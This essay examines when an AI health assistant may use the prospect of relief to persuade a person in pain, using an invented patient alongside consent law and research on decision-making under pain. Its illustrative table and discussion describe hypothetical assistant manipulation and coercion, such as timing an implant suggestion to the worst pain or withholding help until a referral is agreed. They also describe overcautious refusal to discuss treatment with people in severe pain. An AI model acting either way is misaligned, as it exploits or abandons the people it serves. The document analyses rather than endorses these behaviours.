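# Legitimate persuasion by AI when people are in pain or distress

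## The question and the terms it needs

People with lasting pain or distress often want different things on good days and bad ones. Someone who has ruled out surgery or strong drugs while calm may ask for either when the pain becomes severe. Doctors, nurses and families have long had to decide how to respond to that change. Companies that build AI systems now have to decide too, because people in every state of mind ask chatbots about treatments, medical devices and changes of habit. The question is when an AI system may use the prospect of relief to move someone away from their stated values, and when doing so wrongs them.

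### Mara's case

Mara, an invented patient, is 52 and has chronic back pain. One calm afternoon she tells her AI health assistant that she wants no implanted device and no long-term opioids, the family of strong painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. She explains that her brother became dependent on opioids after an injury, and that she would rather put up with some pain than lose her clear head. She also says that she dislikes the idea of hardware in her body and believes an implanted device can never be removed. A few weeks later, at three in the morning and in severe pain, she writes to the assistant that she will take anything.

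The assistant could recommend opioids, an exercise programme or a spinal cord stimulator, which is a surgical implant that sends out electrical pulses near the spine to dull the pain. None of these is likely to help much by four o'clock, because the assistant cannot write prescriptions, exercise takes weeks to work if it works at all, and surgeons book implants well ahead. The most the assistant can get tonight is Mara's agreement, which might take the form of a request for a referral or a message telling her doctor that she has changed her mind.

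A person's *calm preference* is what they say they want when they are not in severe pain or distress. Mara stated hers in the afternoon, and what she writes at night is her *preference under pain*. If she now accepts the implant or the long-term opioids, she is *giving way*: accepting, under pain or distress, something her calm preference ruled out. The term is neutral, because people are sometimes right to give way. Accepting the exercise programme would not be giving way, because she never ruled it out. Getting the implant would also be a *lasting decision*, one that is hard or impossible to undo once the pain has passed. Surgeons can remove a stimulator, contrary to what Mara believes, but doing so takes another operation. The effects of a single night's opioid tablets wear off, but taking them for months can leave a person dependent.

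Relief is a good reason to change one's mind. If a treatment would probably halve Mara's pain, a sensible person in her position would want to know that and would give it weight. Her pain is part of the evidence, and she would have to live through the nights with whatever she decided in the afternoon. But other people and machines can also steer her when she is in severe pain, because she wants it to stop and almost any offer looks better than it did at two in the afternoon.

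So the assistant can bring up the prospect of relief in two ways. It offers relief *as a reason* when it tells her truthfully how much relief she can expect and lets her weigh that against the other things she cares about. It uses relief *as a lever* when it uses her suffering to get her to agree to something that the facts and her own values would not support, for instance by promising that the device will end her pain without mentioning that it might not help her at all.

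The error most people think of first is exploiting someone's suffering by using relief to win their agreement. The opposite error, withholding or delaying relief in the name of a person's earlier values, looks more respectable but is also a wrong in its own right. Suppose the assistant replies that Mara has already ruled out opioids and implants, and suggests returning to the subject when she feels better. If she is thinking clearly and has changed her mind, the assistant is holding her to a decision she has abandoned, and she spends hours in pain as a result. A precaution against the first error can easily lead to the second. For example, an assistant that declines to discuss treatment with anyone in severe pain avoids exploiting them, but is useless to them when they need it most.

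Two further facts about Mara could change the verdict. The first is whether she left an *advance commitment*, an instruction given when calm that is meant to bind her later self. Ethicists also call this a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. The second is whether she gives her *later endorsement*, which means that once the pain has passed, she approves of both the choice and how she came to make it. She could be glad of the implant and still resent the conversation that led to it.

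### Kinds of influence

Medical ethics has plain words for most of the ways an assistant might influence Mara's decision. Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, gave the students they surveyed short definitions of informing, recommending and persuading. They put persuasion in the middle of a range, with informing and recommending on the acceptable side and manipulating and coercing on the other. They did not define manipulating or coercing, and philosophers disagree about manipulation in particular, but a rough understanding of each is enough to start.

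| Kind of influence | Meaning | What it might look like with Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To give someone information or knowledge | The assistant explains what a stimulator is and that it does not help everyone |
| Recommend | To suggest a course of action as advisable | The assistant advises her to ask her doctor about an exercise programme |
| Persuade | To move someone by argument to a belief or a course of action | The assistant points out that surgeons can remove a stimulator, and argues that she should reconsider |
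| Manipulate | To influence someone by bypassing or deceiving their reasoning, or by exploiting a weakness in it | The assistant raises the implant only when her pain is at its worst, because she is likeliest to agree then |
| Coerce | To get someone's compliance by force or threat | The assistant refuses to help her find an out-of-hours doctor until she agrees to a referral for the implant |

"Persuasion" also has a wider sense, which covers any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or chooses. Muckler and colleagues define something closer to *rational persuasion*, which works by true and relevant reasons. The distinction matters because measuring how persuasive an AI system is in the wider sense doesn't show how it persuaded people.

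A single range is also a little misleading, because it suggests that manipulation is persuasion with more pressure. A slight, well-timed hint can be manipulative even when a long, forceful argument is entirely honest. Muckler and colleagues draw a better line when they discuss nudging, which means steering choices in a predictable direction through non-rational processes. They write that nudges exploit a patient's cognitive biases, whereas persuasion appeals to the patient's ability to deliberate. This distinction is about how the influence works, so it can separate two messages that push Mara equally hard.

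Even honest persuasion is controversial among medical students. Of the 237 students at the University of Iowa who completed a survey, nearly all thought that physicians should inform patients (97.5%) and make recommendations (95.8%), but only 55.7% thought that a physician should try to persuade a patient who does not accept a recommendation. Persuasion seemed appropriate to 48.9% when the patient had declined to take up walking to lower his risk of heart disease, and to 64.1% when he was having a heart attack and wanted to leave the hospital. Mara's back pain is miserable but not immediately life-threatening, so her case is closer to that of the patient who declined to walk. The students all attended one school, and fewer than half of those invited replied, so their views are at best a rough guide to medical opinion. Their experience, as distinct from their opinions, suggests that covert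 influence was part of medicine before chatbots, since 44.7% said they had seen a physician try to influence a patient's treatment decision without making this clear to the patient.

### The elements of consent

If Mara goes ahead with an implant, a surgeon will need her informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the term is shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Being informed has two parts, because the doctor must give the patient information and the patient must understand it, so informed consent has four elements.

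- **Disclosure.** Someone has to tell Mara the relevant facts. Courts have used three standards for which facts those are: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own idea of a good life.
- **Understanding.** Mara has to grasp what she hears. Telling does not guarantee it. Many volunteers in medical research misread statistics about risk, or overlook the fact that they may receive a placebo, and so expect too much benefit from taking part.
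- **Capacity.** She must be able to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate this particular decision. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another.
- **Voluntariness.** Her choice must be free from control by others and, on some accounts, from inner pressures such as pain.

Severe pain threatens the last two most directly, and whether it ever defeats them is disputed in both law and philosophy. An assistant with a good memory could do unusually well on the first. The third standard of disclosure is hard for a doctor to meet in a fifteen-minute appointment, but an assistant with a record of what Mara said about her brother and her clear head can identify which facts she would want.

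A substantial intervention on a capable adult is generally impermissible without valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this holds even if the patient agreed to it repeatedly before changing her mind. Mara instead changes her mind from no to yes. If she has capacity at three in the morning, her earlier no does not by itself cancel her later yes. If she lacks capacity, authority passes to an advance directive or to someone who decides on her behalf.

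The reasons for requiring consent do not all support the same answer here. One is protection, since patients are usually the best judges of their own good. That is little help when Mara's own judgments conflict. Another is autonomy, and the answer depends on what autonomy means. For the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, an autonomous person acts freely on a plan of her own choosing, which seems to favour the decision Mara thought through in the afternoon. The philosopher David Enoch has described a different sense, in which autonomy is a domain where a person has the final say, even if she is badly informed. That favours what Mara says now. A third reason, which bioethicists have explored less, is non-domination, the principle that no one should be under another's arbitrary control. It bears less on which of Mara's judgments is right than on how much power the company behind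 the assistant should have over her at either time.

The surgeon's consent form also comes late. By the time Mara signs it, she may have spent weeks thinking of herself as someone who is getting an implant, and the assistant will have done its persuading long before anyone checks her understanding or capacity.

### An assistant in place of a doctor

In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, 34% of American adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). These reasons included learning about treatments (22%) and getting information on something they were uncomfortable talking about (18%). Among people aged 50 to 64, Mara's age group, the share of users was 32%. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information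 at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and over. In a poll that KFF (2026) published in March, 16% of adults said they had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. It is harder to say how many people write in the state Mara is in, since pain is not among Pew's eight reasons.

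Mara cannot reach her doctor at three in the morning, but she can reach the assistant. Many people turn to chatbots when clinics are closed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's healthcare conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by American volunteers and found that health was the main subject of about one in ten. The share, though not necessarily the number, rose to about one in eight around five and six in the morning. The wait for a clinic to open is sometimes an unintended safeguard, because the worst of the pain may have passed before the appointment. But it also leaves people to suffer alone, and some have no appointment to wait for. Among those who use AI for health information, 19% told KFF that a major reason was the cost of seeing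 a provider, and 18% that they had no regular one. Advice to ask a doctor in the morning may be of no use to them.

An assistant may also have a record of dozens of conversations, from good days and bad, while a doctor has notes from a few visits a year. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. It also explains that ChatGPT can form memories from conversations in its new health feature and that users can turn memory off. If Mara's assistant has a record of the afternoon's conversation, it can see that tonight's message contradicts what she said then and ask her about it. The same record would also show at what hour she tends to say yes. With memory off, the assistant would know only that she will take anything tonight, and would have no sign that she ever felt otherwise.

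The assistant cannot examine Mara. It works from what she types and from any records she has connected, and OpenAI warns that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, for example by listing a medicine the patient no longer takes. It cannot test her reflexes or watch her try to stand, so it may miss signs that tonight's pain is a new emergency rather than her old complaint. Capacity is also harder to judge. A doctor at the bedside can see whether a patient follows an explanation or is too exhausted to listen, but a few typed lines show much less.

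The company that runs the assistant may earn money from subscriptions, advertising or referrals, and it may gain from keeping Mara in the conversation or sending her towards one treatment over another. Doctors can have such interests too, but a bias in a widely used system affects everyone who consults it, not only one doctor's patients. Kikuchi and colleagues note that some platforms have been scrutinized for storing and selling people's health data. OpenAI promises not to use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertisements or train its foundation models. If Mara had connected no records, that promise would not cover her message, and her ordinary settings would determine whether OpenAI could train on it.

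## How pain and distress change what people choose

Researchers have observed people changing their minds when pain begins. Childbirth is the best-known case. Its pain comes at a roughly predictable time, so researchers can ask the same woman what she wants before the pain starts, while it lasts and after it ends.

### Eighteen women in labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked 18 pregnant women how they felt about avoiding the pain of childbirth and about avoiding anaesthesia. The women answered about a month before labour, in early labour, in active labour (when contractions become strong and frequent) and after the birth. They preferred to avoid anaesthesia both a month before labour and in early labour. In active labour their preference shifted suddenly towards avoiding pain, and after the birth it shifted back.

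The women's return to their original preference suggests that being in pain changed what they wanted only while it lasted. If they had instead discovered in active labour that the pain was worse than they had imagined, they should have gone on favouring anaesthesia afterwards. *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) reports that the women had also given birth before, in which case they had less to discover.

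Still, the study had only 18 women and no comparison group. Women in labour are often also exhausted, worried about the baby and surrounded by staff, and any of these could have affected their answers. Some women may never have wavered, which an average would not show.

In *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, researchers asked women from prenatal classes whether they wanted an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body. Their answers did not predict who had one, although earlier research had found that such answers did. Pain may have changed some women's minds, but a fast labour or a busy anaesthetist can also prevent a woman from having the epidural she wanted. A change of mind also doesn't show whether consent to an epidural during labour is valid.

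### Why nearness might matter

Christensen-Szalanski explained the shifts by delay discounting, which is people's tendency to give things less weight the further off they are. Researchers often describe it with this formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what something is worth to a person when it arrives, D is the delay until then, and V is what it is worth to them now. The number k measures how steeply the person discounts delayed things. When D is zero, V equals A, and V shrinks as D grows.

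Suppose that a pregnant woman values relief from labour pain at 60. She values having avoided the anaesthetic at 100, but she will feel that satisfaction only ten hours after the moment when she would have had the relief. Let k be 0.2 per hour. These numbers are made up to show how the formula works. If the labour pain is D hours away, then:

- relief is worth 60 / (1 + 0.2D) to her now
- avoiding the anaesthetic is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2(D + 10)), which simplifies to 100 / (3 + 0.2D).

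| Hours until the labour pain | Value now of relief | Value now of avoiding the anaesthetic | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 (a month) | 0.41 | 0.68 | Avoiding the anaesthetic |
| 24 | 10.3 | 12.8 | Avoiding the anaesthetic |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | Relief |
| 0 | 60 | 33.3 | Relief |

Her preference reverses when the pain is ten hours away, although the value she places on each outcome when it arrives has not changed. From a month away, waiting an extra ten hours makes almost no difference, so she prefers the outcome she values more, avoiding the anaesthetic. Once the pain has begun, the same ten hours reduce the value of avoiding the anaesthetic to a third, while relief keeps its full value. After the birth, any future labour is a long way off, so she again prefers to avoid the anaesthetic, which would explain why the women's preferences shifted back.

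This explanation depends on the shape of the curve. Under the main rival formula, exponential discounting, value falls by the same proportion with every hour of delay. If the woman discounted both outcomes exponentially at the same rate, she would keep preferring whichever one she preferred a month before labour.

The result also depends heavily on k. With the values of 60 and 100 and the ten-hour gap, she reverses her choice 15 − 1/k hours before the pain, which is five hours before if k is 0.1. If k is below about 0.067, she never changes her mind. A researcher who already knows when someone switched can usually find a k that fits, so a proper test has to measure k first and then predict the switch.

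Glautier and colleagues (2022) tested for preference reversals in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*. They preregistered the study, committing to a method and analysis before collecting the data. They asked people online to choose between hypothetical sums of money, for example £550 now or £1,000 in six months, and used the answers to estimate how steeply each person discounted £820 and £1,000 for delay. They then gave each person a pair of questions designed to produce a reversal. The person should have preferred £1,000 when both sums were delayed, and £820 when it was available immediately.

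Very few of the 107 people analysed reversed their preferences where the formula predicted they would. Most took the £820 both times. The exponential formula, adjusted to allow a different rate for each sum, predicted the reversals no better. Glautier and colleagues think the reversals may have happened at shorter delays than those tested. Delays averaged more than four years in the second set of questions, compared with about four months in the first, and people were more impatient over the long delays than either formula predicted. The researchers had excluded 175 of the 282 people who finished the first stage, mostly because their answers were erratic or because the exponential formula could not produce a reversal for them.

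Their result leaves open how common reversals are, but it shows that the formula poorly predicts when a particular person will change their mind, at least about hypothetical money over months and years. We can't assume it does better with labour pain over hours. Glautier and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kable and Glimcher (2010) of choices where the formula implied a reversal. Most people did not change their preference, and those who did were as likely to become more patient as less patient.

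Mara's case is a problem for the formula for a simpler reason. Relief from an implant is weeks away whether she thinks about it at two in the afternoon or at three in the morning. The delay hardly changes between those times, but how she feels does, so nearness cannot explain why she changes her mind.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein calls calm states "cold" and states such as pain, hunger and craving "hot". People in one kind of state find it hard to appreciate how they would think and choose in the other, a difficulty known as the *hot-cold empathy gap*.

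The gap runs in both directions. People in a hot state underestimate its influence on them, so they overestimate how stable their present wishes are. At three in the morning Mara may feel certain that she will still want the implant next month. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how people in a cold state underestimate how much an emotional situation would change their attitudes, preferences and behaviour. In the afternoon Mara may be just as certain that she can put up with the pain.

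Calm people misjudge others in the same way. Van Boven and colleagues argue that we predict how someone will react to an emotional situation by first imagining how we would react, then adjusting for how that person differs from us. In one of their studies, students read about three hikers who had gone without food for several days, and 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' place. The first step can go wrong when a nurse who is not in pain underestimates what the pain would do to anybody, and this may happen even if the nurse knows the patient very well.

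Loewenstein argues that this can lead healthcare workers to undertreat pain. It is unlikely to be the only cause, since doctors may also hold back strong drugs for fear of side effects or dependence. The people who write an AI assistant's rules could make the same error, since they are presumably comfortable when they decide how long someone in severe pain should wait before the assistant will discuss stronger treatment.

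*What Constitutes Torture?* describes experiments in which pain changed people's moral judgments. People feeling a mild version of the pain that an interrogation method causes were more likely to call the method torture, or unethical, than people who were not in pain. This difference does not by itself show which group was wrong. People in pain might have overestimated how much the method hurts, the others might have underestimated it, or both might have happened.

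People also misjudge why they acted as they did in the past. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that tired people attributed behaviour mainly to physical states such as fatigue, while rested people underestimated those states and looked for other explanations. They did this with their own past behaviour as well as other people's, and the tendency was hard to overcome. This complicates relying on a person's later endorsement of a choice. If Mara feels better the morning after a bad night, she may attribute her request for opioids to weakness or bad advice and forget how much the pain had to do with it. Her disapproval would be sincere, but her current state would be affecting her judgement too.

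### Choosing after pain and during it

Read and Loewenstein used a bucket of ice water to test whether people who are not in pain underestimate how much it would affect their choices. They recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most of them held one hand in water at about 2°C for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. A control group saw the bucket and heard about the task but kept their hands dry.

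Everyone then considered 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 for putting a hand in the water a week later for one, three, five, seven or nine minutes. The experimenters explained that they would pick one offer at random and act on the person's answer to it, so accepting an offer carelessly could lead to pain.

The people who had not felt the water accepted an average of 9.9 of the 15 offers, and those who had felt it accepted 4.2. When the experimenters let everyone reconsider on the day, the averages were 8.1 and 3.9. Yet the two groups gave almost the same ratings, on seven-point scales, of how intense and how distressing the pain was, or would be. People can apparently rate a pain sensibly without appreciating how much they would do to avoid it. Mara's calm estimate that a bad night is "six out of ten" therefore gives her assistant little evidence of what she would give up to end one.

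The experimenters also varied what people paid attention to. They told some participants that the study was about the perception of cold, and others that it was about manual dexterity, which distracted them from the pain. Among the distracted participants, those who considered the offers right away accepted an average of 2.6, and those who first considered them a week later accepted 5.6. Among people who had concentrated on the cold, the delay made no reliable difference (4.7 and 3.9). Read and Loewenstein suggest that distracted people remember mainly their distress, which they cannot bring back once it has passed, while people who attend to the sensation store a lasting description of it. The comparison between the distracted groups included only 37 people, so it needs repeating before anyone bases advice on it.

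People do remember pain, however. Read and Loewenstein's review of earlier research found that patients' ratings of past pain usually stay close to the ratings they gave at the time. The review found little evidence for the common belief that women quickly forget labour pain, and in one careful study women remembered it as worse than it had been. People may lose the urge to escape the pain but still know that it was bad.

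Unlike participants in the ice-water experiment, volunteers in other laboratory research made choices while in pain. They decided about real money while a probe heated their forearm to around the most they could tolerate. They took a smaller sum immediately, instead of a larger one a few days later, in 28% of choices under pain and 22% without it. Under pain, they also gambled slightly more often when they stood to gain (68% of the time, against 63% without pain), though not reliably more often when they stood to lose. The money could not stop the heat, so the pain affected decisions unrelated to it. But the effects were small, and most choices were the same with and without pain.

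Any such effect may fade once the pain stops. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies in which experimenters put people under stress, for instance with very cold water or a speech in front of judges, and then had them choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Overall, the stress had no detectable effect on how impatient people were, although the margin of error was wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible. A 2014 meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues had found a moderate to large effect, but it included studies that measured stress by questionnaire instead of causing it. The 2024 result is evidence against the idea that any recent distress makes people favor immediate rewards. It does not conflict with the result from the heated probe, because Forbes and colleagues left out experiments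 in which people chose while the stressor was still going on.

Pain that lasts for years is harder to study because researchers cannot assign people to have it. Białaszek, Mizak and colleagues (2023), in *The role of chronic pain and pain anxiety in delay discounting*, compared 255 people with and without chronic pain. Those with chronic pain tended to discount future pain more steeply, meaning they gave less weight to pain that was further off. The researchers could not tell from this comparison whether chronic pain causes steeper discounting.

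If it does, long-term pain could make Mara more reluctant to have the implant, even if a bad night makes her more willing to ask for it. An operation brings extra pain soon in exchange for the chance of less pain later. Someone who discounts future pain steeply will give much more weight to the operation's pain than to the years of back pain afterwards, and so may turn the operation down.

### Craving, fear and low mood

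Loewenstein had other states in mind besides pain, including craving. The reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment in which Sayette and colleagues (2008) asked smokers to predict how much they would value smoking at a later session. Some were craving a cigarette when they made the prediction, and those who were not predicted too low a value. This could explain why people who are trying to quit agree to meet friends at a bar, confident that they can resist smoking.

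The example matters for an assistant that recommends changes of habit. When calm, a smoker is likely to make a plan to quit that is too easy to abandon. When a craving comes and the smoker asks the assistant to forget the plan, the assistant faces much the same conflict as it does with Mara, except that what would bring relief is also what the smoker is trying to give up.

Fear and sadness affect choice differently. In experiments by Raghunathan and Pham (1999), sad people leaned towards risky options with high rewards, while anxious people leaned towards safe ones. Someone frightened by a new diagnosis might therefore avoid an operation they would accept if they were sad instead. There is less evidence on lasting distress. Forbes and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that found a small correlation (0.14) between symptoms of post-traumatic stress and steeper discounting, but this doesn't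 show whether either causes the other.

Reminding people of something distressing seems to have little effect on their choices. In *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, Tunney and Raybould (2022) repeated two experiments in which such reminders had apparently changed how people weighed the present against the future. One used images of poverty and the other had people think about their own death. Neither effect replicated, although a third experiment, in which people imagined events in their own future, replicated closely. The two failures are a reason not to apply results about severe pain, such as that of active labour, to everyone who sounds worried, such as a person who mentions a frightening news story to a chatbot.

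Low mood can also last longer than labour pain or craving. A few weeks before the bad night, Mara told her assistant what she wanted. But someone who has been depressed for two years may have no recent calm preference, and the wishes they expressed before the illness may date from when they had a different job or marriage.

### Which choice is the mistake?

The ice-water experiment suggests that people can choose badly even when calm, because they may not know what the pain will be like. The people who agreed to the most pain had never felt the water, and they knew least about what they were accepting. Similarly, if Mara has had an easy month, she may have only a faint idea in the afternoon of what she is asking herself to bear at night.

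People in pain can also get facts wrong. Someone awake at three in the morning may believe the pain will never ease, even though it has always eased by breakfast, and may accept a lasting decision because of that mistake. Smokers in Sayette and colleagues' experiment made a factual error too. They predicted how much they would value a cigarette in a later session, and those who were calm when they made the prediction got it wrong.

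The women in labour, by contrast, said what they wanted and later wanted something else. Neither wish was a prediction, so no measurement could show that either was an error. Mara's belief that surgeons can never remove a stimulator is false at any time of day. But it is up to her how much sleep to give up for a clear head, and no experiment could show whether she judged that better in the afternoon or at night.

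## Whether pain invalidates consent

A surgeon needs Mara's valid consent but does not need to know whether she judged better in the afternoon or at night, since people can validly consent to things they later regret. But if severe pain invalidates consent, her agreement at three in the morning does not count, however sincere it is. Pain might do this by taking away her capacity to decide or by making her choice involuntary.

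If a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides for her, and may well decide to relieve her pain. If she has capacity but is under pressure, the decision is still hers, and the people around her should try to reduce the pressure.

### Measuring capacity

The best-known way to measure the four abilities that make up capacity is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview of about 20 minutes. The interviewer tells the patient about her condition, the proposed treatment and its benefits and risks, and then asks questions. If the patient misunderstands something, the interviewer explains it again and asks again. The interviewer gives two points for an adequate answer, one for a partly adequate answer and none for an inadequate answer. These points are combined into a score for each ability, and the four scores add up to a maximum of 20.

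| Ability | What Mara would have to do | Questions | Maximum score | Score needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain in her own words what a stimulator does and what can go wrong | 13 | 6 | More than 4 |
| Appreciation | Recognise that these facts apply to her, including the chance that it will not help | 2 | 4 | More than 2 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and work out how each would affect her life | 4 | 8 | More than 5 |
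| Expressing a choice | State a clear and coherent choice | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Mara's message that she will take anything is little evidence of the first three abilities, and it barely expresses a choice, since it names no treatment. Her belief that surgeons can never remove a stimulator would count against her understanding only if she still held it after someone explained the facts.

The interview's designers set no pass marks because they meant it to show degrees of ability. Other researchers later proposed the pass marks in the last column, under which a patient who fails on any one ability counts as lacking capacity.

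d’Ussel (2024) and four colleagues tried the interview on 27 people making their first visit to a French pain clinic, in *Assessment of decision-making autonomy in chronic pain patients*. Thirteen had a perfect score of 20. Seven lost points but passed on every ability, which the researchers called a mild deficit. The other seven failed on at least one, which they called a major deficit. The patients' own doctors, relying on their impressions, gave an opinion on 25 of them and thought that 22 had no deficit. They had noticed a problem in only two of the seven patients with a major one.

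A quarter of the people at a pain clinic had a "major deficit" that their doctors usually failed to notice, but this may not mean that they could not consent to treatment. Those patients scored 16.7 out of 20 on average. The pass marks can also give a higher-scoring patient a worse rating. Someone who drops a single point for expressing a choice scores 19 and has a major deficit, while someone who drops four points across the other abilities can score 16 and have a mild one. Most of the major deficits were in expressing a choice, and a patient may be undecided at the end of a first appointment.

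The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people without pain would lose a point or two. d'Ussel and colleagues associate lower scores with nociplastic pain, which is pain without clear evidence of damage to tissue or nerves. But in their own data, perfect scores were more common among patients with this kind of pain (11 of 18) than among the others (two of nine). They compared the scores with the type, location and duration of the pain, but not with how much it hurt during the interview, so the study tells us little about Mara's capacity on a bad night.

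### Pain and pressure in court

In *Re MB* (1997), the English Court of Appeal accepted that pain, shock, fatigue and drugs can take away a patient's capacity, but only when their effects are so severe that the patient has lost the ability to decide. The patient, a pregnant woman, had agreed to a caesarean section but refused the anaesthetic injection because she was terrified of needles. The court held that panic had temporarily taken away her capacity and that the doctors could go ahead. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which now governs these cases in England and Wales, presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise.

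Doctors can treat a patient who lacks capacity if the treatment is in her best interests. If Mara were in too much pain to decide anything, relieving the pain at once would usually be in her interests. An implant could wait until she was able to decide about it herself.

*Re T* (1992) was about pressure from another person. A young woman who was 34 weeks pregnant went into hospital after a car accident. After spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, she told staff she did not want a blood transfusion. The Court of Appeal held that her refusal did not bind the doctors, partly because her mother's influence had overborne her will. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges, said that relatives may argue strongly with a patient as long as she still decides for herself, but that patients who are tired, in pain or depressed are less able to resist. An argument that Mara could easily reject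 in the afternoon might therefore overbear her will at night.

In the Canadian case of *Beausoleil v. Sisters of Charity* (1966), the pressure came from hospital staff. *Bioethics for clinicians* (Etchells, Sharpe and colleagues, 1996) describes how a young woman awaiting spinal surgery repeatedly asked for a general anaesthetic and refused a spinal one. After she was sedated, the anaesthetist talked her into the spinal anaesthetic, which left her paralysed. A witness recalled that staff kept offering it until she grew tired and told them to do as they wished. The judge ruled her agreement involuntary because her words showed exhaustion and defeat. She had given way, as Mara might, and the court looked closely at how the staff had brought this about.

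A patient in pain is also entitled to the same information as anyone else. *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* (Nitzani, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) summarises the leading British case, *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015). A woman brought the case because her doctors had not properly informed her about the risks of a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court ruled that doctors must discuss reasonable alternatives and disclose every *material* risk, meaning any risk that would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position or to that particular patient.

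The risk of opioid dependence is clearly material to Mara because of her brother, and she does not have to ask about it. In *Wyatt v. Curtis* (2003), the court doubted that it made sense to expect patients to ask about a risk when they may not know there is anything to ask about.

### Consent to an epidural

Staff on labour wards regularly have to get consent from women in severe pain. *Maternity healthcare professionals' experiences of supporting women in decision-making* (Hardman, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports on seven focus groups with 24 midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists from one large maternity unit in south-west England. The midwives and anaesthetists felt that many women in severe pain could not weigh up the risks and benefits of an epidural. One anaesthetist described women screaming for one, and thought they would not listen even if the risk of death were one in two.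 A midwife said that a woman in so much pain will agree to anything, and so cannot give true consent.

Some staff also admitted to choosing facts that favoured their own view. One trainee obstetrician gave women the figures for babies' admission to intensive care when the trainee did not want to induce labour, but might omit them otherwise. A woman given only some of the relevant figures would be badly informed even if she were in no pain.

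Nitzani and colleagues interviewed 14 first-time mothers who had epidurals during induced labour at a London hospital. Most of those who asked for an epidural did so because they expected severe pain, not because they already had it. Pain was more of a problem later, when they had to give formal consent. Most received a leaflet about the risks only just before consenting, and several said they had read it when they had not, to avoid delaying the epidural. One woman remembered the anaesthetist going through the risks during heavy contractions, when she "would have done anything to make them stop".

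Almost half of the women felt pain, tiredness or opioid drugs made it harder to take part in the consent process. In an earlier study by Fröhlich and colleagues, 79% of women thought the discomfort of labour affected their ability to give informed consent.

Staff could have prevented some of these problems. The few women who received the leaflet soon after reaching the labour ward had time to read and think about it. Most of the 14 said the anaesthetist never checked whether they had understood. One woman who thought there had been a check remembered questions about her name, date of birth and which treatment she was getting.

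The study was small, and 12 of the women had university degrees. Ten others declined, mainly because they were in pain, were tired or thought the interview would take too long, so the researchers may have missed some of the worst experiences.

Neither group of researchers tested anyone's capacity, and a woman who does not listen may still be able to understand. She may have decided on an epidural weeks ago and have good reason to cut the conversation short. The women who pretended to have read the leaflet knew that reading it would mean more time in pain. In some studies women recalled very little about the risks, while in others they recalled them very well, particularly when researchers asked soon after the epidural.

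### The argument that pain makes consent involuntary

Suppose that Mara understands everything about the stimulator and can reason about it well, but would never have agreed to it if she were not in agony. She has capacity, but someone could still object to her consent with this argument:

1. Consent is valid only if it is free of controlling pressure.
2. Severe pain is controlling pressure.
3. So consent given in severe pain is not valid.

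Most bioethicists would accept some version of the first premise. The word "controlling" matters because almost every decision involves some pressure. In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) contrasts an armed robber with a robber who only threatens to mock the victim. We expect people to resist mockery, so someone who hands over money to avoid it cannot claim they had no choice.

Severe pain seems much closer to being threatened with a gun than to being mocked. Etchells and colleagues recognise that force, coercion or manipulation can limit a patient's freedom to decide from outside, and that factors such as pain can limit it from inside. Their example is a man with prostate cancer that has spread to his bones, who has to make some decisions while in severe pain, at least until it is treated.

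Roberts (2002), in *Informed Consent and the Capacity for Voluntarism*, defines a voluntary choice as one that fits a person's authentic sense of what is good and right, given their situation, values and history. Pain can push someone to decide out of desperation, without regard for their values or past choices. Mara's request at night fits this description, since she has valued a clear head for years and now says she will take anything.

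Roberts also cites studies in which good pain control radically changed patients' decisions, including decisions about end-of-life care. This is good evidence that pain affects what people choose, but it does not prove that their earlier choices were involuntary. A dying patient who refuses further treatment while in agony, and accepts it once the pain is under control, faces a different choice the second time, because living longer now involves less pain. The refusal may have been reasonable for someone who expected the agony to continue.

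Neither Etchells and colleagues nor Roberts concludes that consent in severe pain is always invalid. Roberts treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and asks for greater clarity and commitment when the stakes are high. By that standard, Mara could easily consent to an ordinary painkiller at three in the morning, but consenting to an implant would take more of both. Roberts also notes that suffering can make people clearer about what they value. Similarly, *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials*, a review of the ethics of research on newborn babies, lists stress, anxiety and pain among the possible obstacles to parents' consent, but reports that some writers think these can help people decide autonomously.

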